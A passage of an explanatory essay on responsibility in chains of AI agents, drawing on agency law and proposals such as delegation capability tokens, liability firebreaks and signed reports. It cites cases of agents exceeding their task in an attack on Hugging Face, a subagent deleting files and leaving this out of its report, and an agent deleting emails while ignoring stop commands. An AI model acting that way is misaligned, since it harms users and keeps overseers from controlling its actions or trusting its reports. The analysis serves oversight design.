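Questioning every agent in a chain may take too many resources, and some delegates have no internal state that a reporter could read. Another approach is to make whoever delegates a task answer for the result, whether or not they knew what would go wrong. The law has long had such rules for people, because clients and employers rarely see everything others do on their behalf.

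### Agents, subagents and facts that nobody passed on

In the law of agency, an agent is someone who agrees to act for another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), an influential summary of the American rules, defines a subagent as a person whom an agent appoints to do work that the agent has agreed to do for the principal. The appointing agent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. The subagent is an agent of both the principal and the appointing agent, and so owes duties to both.

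An agent needs authority to appoint a subagent. Kolt (2025) explains in *Governing AI Agents* that an agent usually has this authority in only two cases. The first is when the agent reasonably believes, based on something the principal has said or done, that the principal consents. The second is an emergency in which the agent cannot reach the principal and must act to protect the principal's interests.

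Under section 2351 of the California Civil Code, an agent who lawfully appoints a subagent is not responsible to third persons for what the subagent does, even if the agent is responsible to the principal. The subagent represents the principal directly, so an injured third person would normally pursue the subagent or the principal.

Another rule attributes, or "imputes", an agent's knowledge to its principal. In dealings with third parties, the principal has notice of any fact material to the agent's duties that the agent knows or has reason to know, even if the agent never passed it on. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) calls this a "quintessential example of a legal fiction", since the principal may never have heard of the fact. A federal appeals court relied on the rule in a dispute over a manufacturer's purchase terms, in a ruling quoted by the American Law Institute.

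The rule does not cover facts that the agent has a duty to someone else to keep secret. It also has an "adverse interest" exception, which *Imputation, the Adverse Interest Exception, and the Curious Case of the Restatement* (Loewenstein, 2013) describes as covering knowledge that an agent acquires through conduct entirely adverse to the principal. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Adverse Interest Exception*, applies a similar idea to an agent's acts. If an agent acted only for their own purposes or a third party's, the acts do not count as the principal's. But the jury may still hold the principal liable if the other side dealt with the agent in good faith and the agent acted within their authority. The instruction also allows for cases in which the principal ratified the acts or knowingly benefited from them.

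### A diamond sold through a subagent

Suppose Ruth asks a dealer to sell her diamond. With her permission, the dealer appoints Tom to show the stone to buyers and answer their questions. One buyer asks Ruth to promise in writing that she knows of no hidden defect. She has heard of none, so she signs. The table gives four versions of what happens next.

| What Tom did or saw | Who knew | Does the law treat Ruth as having notice? |
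|---|---|---|
| He saw that someone had filled a crack with glass, and told nobody | Tom | Yes, because the stone's condition was material to his job |
| He overlooked signs of the filling that he should have recognised | Nobody | Probably, because he had reason to know |
| The filling left no sign that he could have found | Nobody | No |
| He stole the diamond and gave the buyer a fake | Tom | Generally no, because he acted only for himself, though Ruth may still be liable to a buyer who trusted him in good faith |

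In every version, Ruth would truthfully deny knowing of a defect. In the first, the buyer can still claim against her, and she can claim against the dealer, who is responsible to her for Tom's conduct despite knowing no more than she did. As the definition is worded, the dealer is also responsible to her for the theft.

None of this would have helped a buyer who questioned Ruth before the sale. The rule determines who bears the loss but gives her no information that could prevent one. It does give her a reason to look for that information. The law treats her as knowing what Tom knows, so she gains nothing by staying ignorant. If it considered only what she had actually heard, she would do better to tell Tom not to report defects.

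The rule can also combine facts that no single person knows. If the two warehouse agents were people, their employer would have notice of both the ventilation shutdown and the solvent delivery. The rule's wording does not settle whether a court should treat the employer as knowing what the two facts imply together.

### From people to AI systems

These rules do not apply directly to an AI subagent. Kolt reports an apparent consensus that an AI system cannot be an agent under common law. A comment in the Restatement calls computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", though it adds that this is the position "at present". Since an AI system is not a legal person, responsibility has to fall on its developers, deployers or users. Kolt notes that liability is hard to divide when several of them contributed to the same harm.

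Applying agency law to AI systems unchanged could make this worse. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who points out that a person's liability for an agent's wrongs depends on how much control the person has over the agent. Under that rule, the operator of a more autonomous AI system would be less likely to have to pay for the harm it causes.

Kolt describes one view that the case for applying agency law to AI systems gets stronger as they become more autonomous. Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt also quotes, replies that the comparison with human agents stops being useful at that point, because it presumes that the AI system itself bears some responsibility. Chesterman has the better argument about compensation, since a chain of AI subagents contains nobody to sue until it reaches a company or a person. The comparison is more useful for deciding what a delegator should be allowed to do.

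*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) takes this second approach. It argues against applying agency law directly and instead treats it as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet. This differs little from Kolt's approach, since he also uses the law to analyse the problem without asking how courts would apply it. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) criticises Kolt for offering no concrete technical way to achieve his ideals, and considers how to use agency law in training models. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) objects that work of this kind relies heavily on common law and leaves out civil, religious and customary law.

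The requirement of authority applies well to AI systems. Developers can forbid a model to start or recruit another agent without permission. A model has the information to report honestly whether it has given work to another agent, even if it cannot predict what harm will follow. An overseer enforcing this rule could have stopped the coordinator PHASEONE[big] after its first assignment, days before the attack on Hugging Face, without predicting what the work would lead to.

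A subagent's duty to the principal may also apply to AI subagents. Kolt asks whether they should disclose information only to the AI agent that appointed them or also to the human principal. If they had to inform the principal, the subagent that deleted old files would have to tell the user, even if it left this out of its answer to the orchestrator. But Kolt points out that the user may know much less about the subagent than the AI agent does, so these reports might be hard to interpret.

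Imputing knowledge is harder, because a court would have to decide what the AI subagent knew or had reason to know. Finding out what it knew is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge again, this time after the harm, and deciding what it had reason to know requires a standard for what a competent model should notice. Until courts can do both, the law could more easily hold a company liable for the harm itself than for what its subagents knew.

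Legal agency also requires consent from both sides. The security vendors whose scanners ran Claude Mythos 5's malicious package never agreed to act for anyone, so they would not count as its subagents even if the law treated AI systems as people. Rules about appointing delegates therefore do not cover parties who don't know they are taking part.

### Choosing a delegate and limiting what it can do

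*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper by three Google DeepMind researchers, proposes technical mechanisms for some of these duties. It describes a market where AI agents and people bid for tasks, and where contracts, permissions and signed records follow each task down the chain of delegation. The paper presents a design and does not report a test of the whole system.

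The delegator has to decide how it will verify the result before it chooses a delegate. If a task is too subjective, expensive or complicated to verify, the delegator splits it into smaller parts until it can verify each one. Tomašev and colleagues call this contract-first decomposition. But the check covers only what the contract specifies. An orchestrator that asks for a results table can compare the table with the paper it came from, but it will learn about deleted files only if the contract also requires a list of every file the subagent changed.

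The delegator then compares bids on cost, speed, privacy and the risk of failure. Bidders support their claims with digital certificates and a record of past work. The framework distinguishes reputation, an agent's public record, from trust, a particular delegator's judgement about a particular task. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that an agent could build a good reputation by accepting only easy jobs. They suggest credentials for specific skills, signed by other agents, and scores for how an agent works as well as for its results. Like the security firm's record, these credentials and scores would not reflect thefts that nobody had discovered.

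Limits on permissions do not depend on such judgements. When a delegate passes on part of its task, it is allowed to pass on only the access needed for that part. Tomašev and colleagues propose "delegation capability tokens" for this, which are digital passes with built-in restrictions. A token might let an agent read one project folder and do nothing else. Each agent in the chain can add restrictions before passing the token on. If an agent's reputation suddenly drops or a monitor detects suspicious behaviour, the system cancels the active tokens along the whole chain.

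A token like this could have saved the old files. The subagent would have tried to delete them, the system would have refused, and the subagent would have had to ask for more space. The delegator would only have needed to know that reading a paper does not require permission to delete anything, so nobody would have had to foresee the deletion.

A restriction in an access token also lasts longer than one in a prompt. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, describes a researcher at Meta who told an agent to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. The agent's memory system dropped the instruction, and the agent began deleting messages in bulk and continued after she sent commands to stop. With read-only access, it could not have deleted anything, even after losing the instruction.

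Some harmful tasks need the same permissions as harmless ones. A guard has to get close to a diamond to protect it, for example, and that access would also allow theft. Huang adds that a series of permitted operations can produce an outcome nobody approved. A user might approve 47 steps one by one without learning where they lead. Under a test Huang takes from the DeepMind framework, an instruction grants a licence instead of defining a task if nobody can formally specify the expected outcome. By that standard, most open-ended use of AI agents is licensing, which leaves open who is responsible when nobody specified an outcome.

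### Following responsibility through several steps

Suppose agent A delegates a task to B, and B delegates part of it to C. A has no contract with C and may have no way to observe it. Under the proposal, the work and the responsibility move through the chain as follows:

1. C completes its part, and B checks it. B might inspect the result itself, pay an auditor, have several agents vote on it, or ask for a cryptographic proof that C ran a particular program correctly.
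2. B writes a report on C's performance, signs it cryptographically and sends it to A with B's own work.
3. A checks B's work, then checks the signed records to confirm that B verified C's part. A is really monitoring B's ability to monitor C, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party certify B's methods.
4. If C's mistake causes A a loss, A holds B liable under their contract, and B seeks compensation from C. B cannot escape by blaming its subcontractor.

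This resembles the Restatement's treatment of an agent who appoints a subagent, but it relies on contracts between neighbours in the chain. It therefore covers losses to A much more fully than losses to a stranger who has no contract with anyone in the chain.

The person who started a long chain of delegation cannot reasonably audit every step. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the person for renewed authority. A permanent record would show who delegated what to whom. In the attack on Hugging Face, such a record would have spared investigators much of the work of reconstructing the assignments, if the agents had used the official system.

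Delegates would also put up money before starting, which they could lose if the delegator successfully challenged the result. After the period for challenges ends, a newly discovered error lowers the delegate's reputation, but the delegate can no longer lose the money. If someone discovered a fake diamond a year later, only the security firm's reputation would therefore suffer.

Tomašev and colleagues expect reputation to give agents a strong economic reason to be reliable. Kolt is more doubtful about using such incentives on AI systems, which do not necessarily care about money or reputation. Training them to care about their own resources could create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to prevent. He adds that AI agents often cause harm because they lack competence, and a penalty does not make them more competent. The deposits are more likely to influence the companies that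 own the agents, since those companies can test, retrain or withdraw them.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature shows who made a report and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the report is true. In the hired guard story, the guard could sign a statement that the diamond was on its pedestal all night. The firm's agent could check the camera footage, find nothing wrong and sign its own statement in good faith. The SmartVault AI would then receive a complete chain of valid signatures even though the diamond had been stolen.

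The record would still help afterwards by leading the owners to the guard. It might also deter a guard who expected someone to discover the fake. But more documentation can make a delegator too trusting. When Mao and colleagues proved to one orchestrator that its subagents' identity labels were genuine, final harm increased.

Cryptographic proofs have a similar limit. They can show that a delegate ran an agreed program on agreed data, without revealing the data. If the program has a harmful fault that nobody has noticed, the proof will still be valid, because the delegate did run the agreed program.

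A delegate could instead question the task it receives. Tomašev and colleagues worry about chains in which each agent carries out any instruction that does not break an explicit rule, so a harmful request passes from A to B to C without anyone considering it. They want agents to recognise when a permitted request is ambiguous enough to challenge or refer to a person. They acknowledge that a harmful purpose often becomes clear only when someone combines the results of several tasks. The agent booking Sunday's solvent delivery, for example, would see nothing ambiguous in its instructions.

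### Writing the duty into a model's training

Tokens and contracts work only where someone has set them up. Developers can also try to train models to delegate carefully wherever they are used. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends Claude to have, and plays a crucial role in Claude's training. Written principles of this kind can influence an orchestrator that has no token system or formal contract.

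A useful written rule for delegation would cover what the orchestrator can control. It could require the orchestrator to pass on the user's restrictions in full, mark any assumption it adds, and treat a subagent's answer as a claim that may need checking. If GPT-5 had marked "film" as its own guess when it delegated the question about *The Calamity Club*, the subagent would have had a reason to look again at the novel in its search results.

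Overseers could also question a model about such duties. An orchestrator may be unable to report whether a subagent deleted anything, but it can report whether it checked. If it honestly answers that it did not, the overseers could refuse to approve the result until it has checked, or inspect the files themselves.

A written rule is weaker than a technical limit because the model might not follow it. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face acknowledged that they were exceeding their task but continued. One developer's rule also doesn't bind a delegate that another company trained.

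### What checking costs

In the earlier example of 40 delegated tasks with independent 2% risks, the chance of at least one harm was about 55%. If a check before each task takes effect would catch 80% of the harms, the risk per task falls to 0.4%, and the chance of at least one falls to

1 − 0.996⁴⁰ ≈ 0.15

or about 15%. If the check cannot detect the harm at all, as when a camera inspects a perfect fake, the chance stays at 55% and the money is wasted.

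Liability affects whether a company will pay for the checks. Let p be the risk of harm, d the chance that a check catches it, H the cost of the harm and t the chance that someone traces the harm to the company and makes it pay. A company that considers only its own costs will pay c for a check if

c < t × p × d × H

With the figures above, if every harm is traced, a $10 check saves the company money when the harm would cost more than $625. If only one harm in ten is traced, the company saves money by skipping the check unless the harm would cost more than $6,250. The victims lose the same amount either way. A record of who delegated what raises t, so it can prevent harm as well as help to assign blame. It does little for harms that nobody notices, such as the solvent that builders dump in a river.

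Tomašev and colleagues accept that checking makes delegation slower and more expensive. They would let short, low-risk tasks skip most of the checks, which could cost more than the tasks are worth. They also expect competition to give agents a reason to skip expensive checks, and warn that people with less money may have to rely on unverified work. To address this, they would require minimum checks for certain classes of task, such as financial transactions and handling health data.

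Tomašev and colleagues warn that overseers who are asked to approve too many steps will start approving them without much thought. A person may then be blamed for decisions they had no real control over. The proposed system would therefore interrupt people mainly when a task is critical or its outcome is uncertain.

That saves attention, but it again depends on what the delegator knows. A delegator that is unaware of a danger will classify the task as routine and give it the lightest checks. A fixed rule, such as requiring approval for every deletion, doesn't rely on that judgement, but it interrupts people for many harmless deletions.
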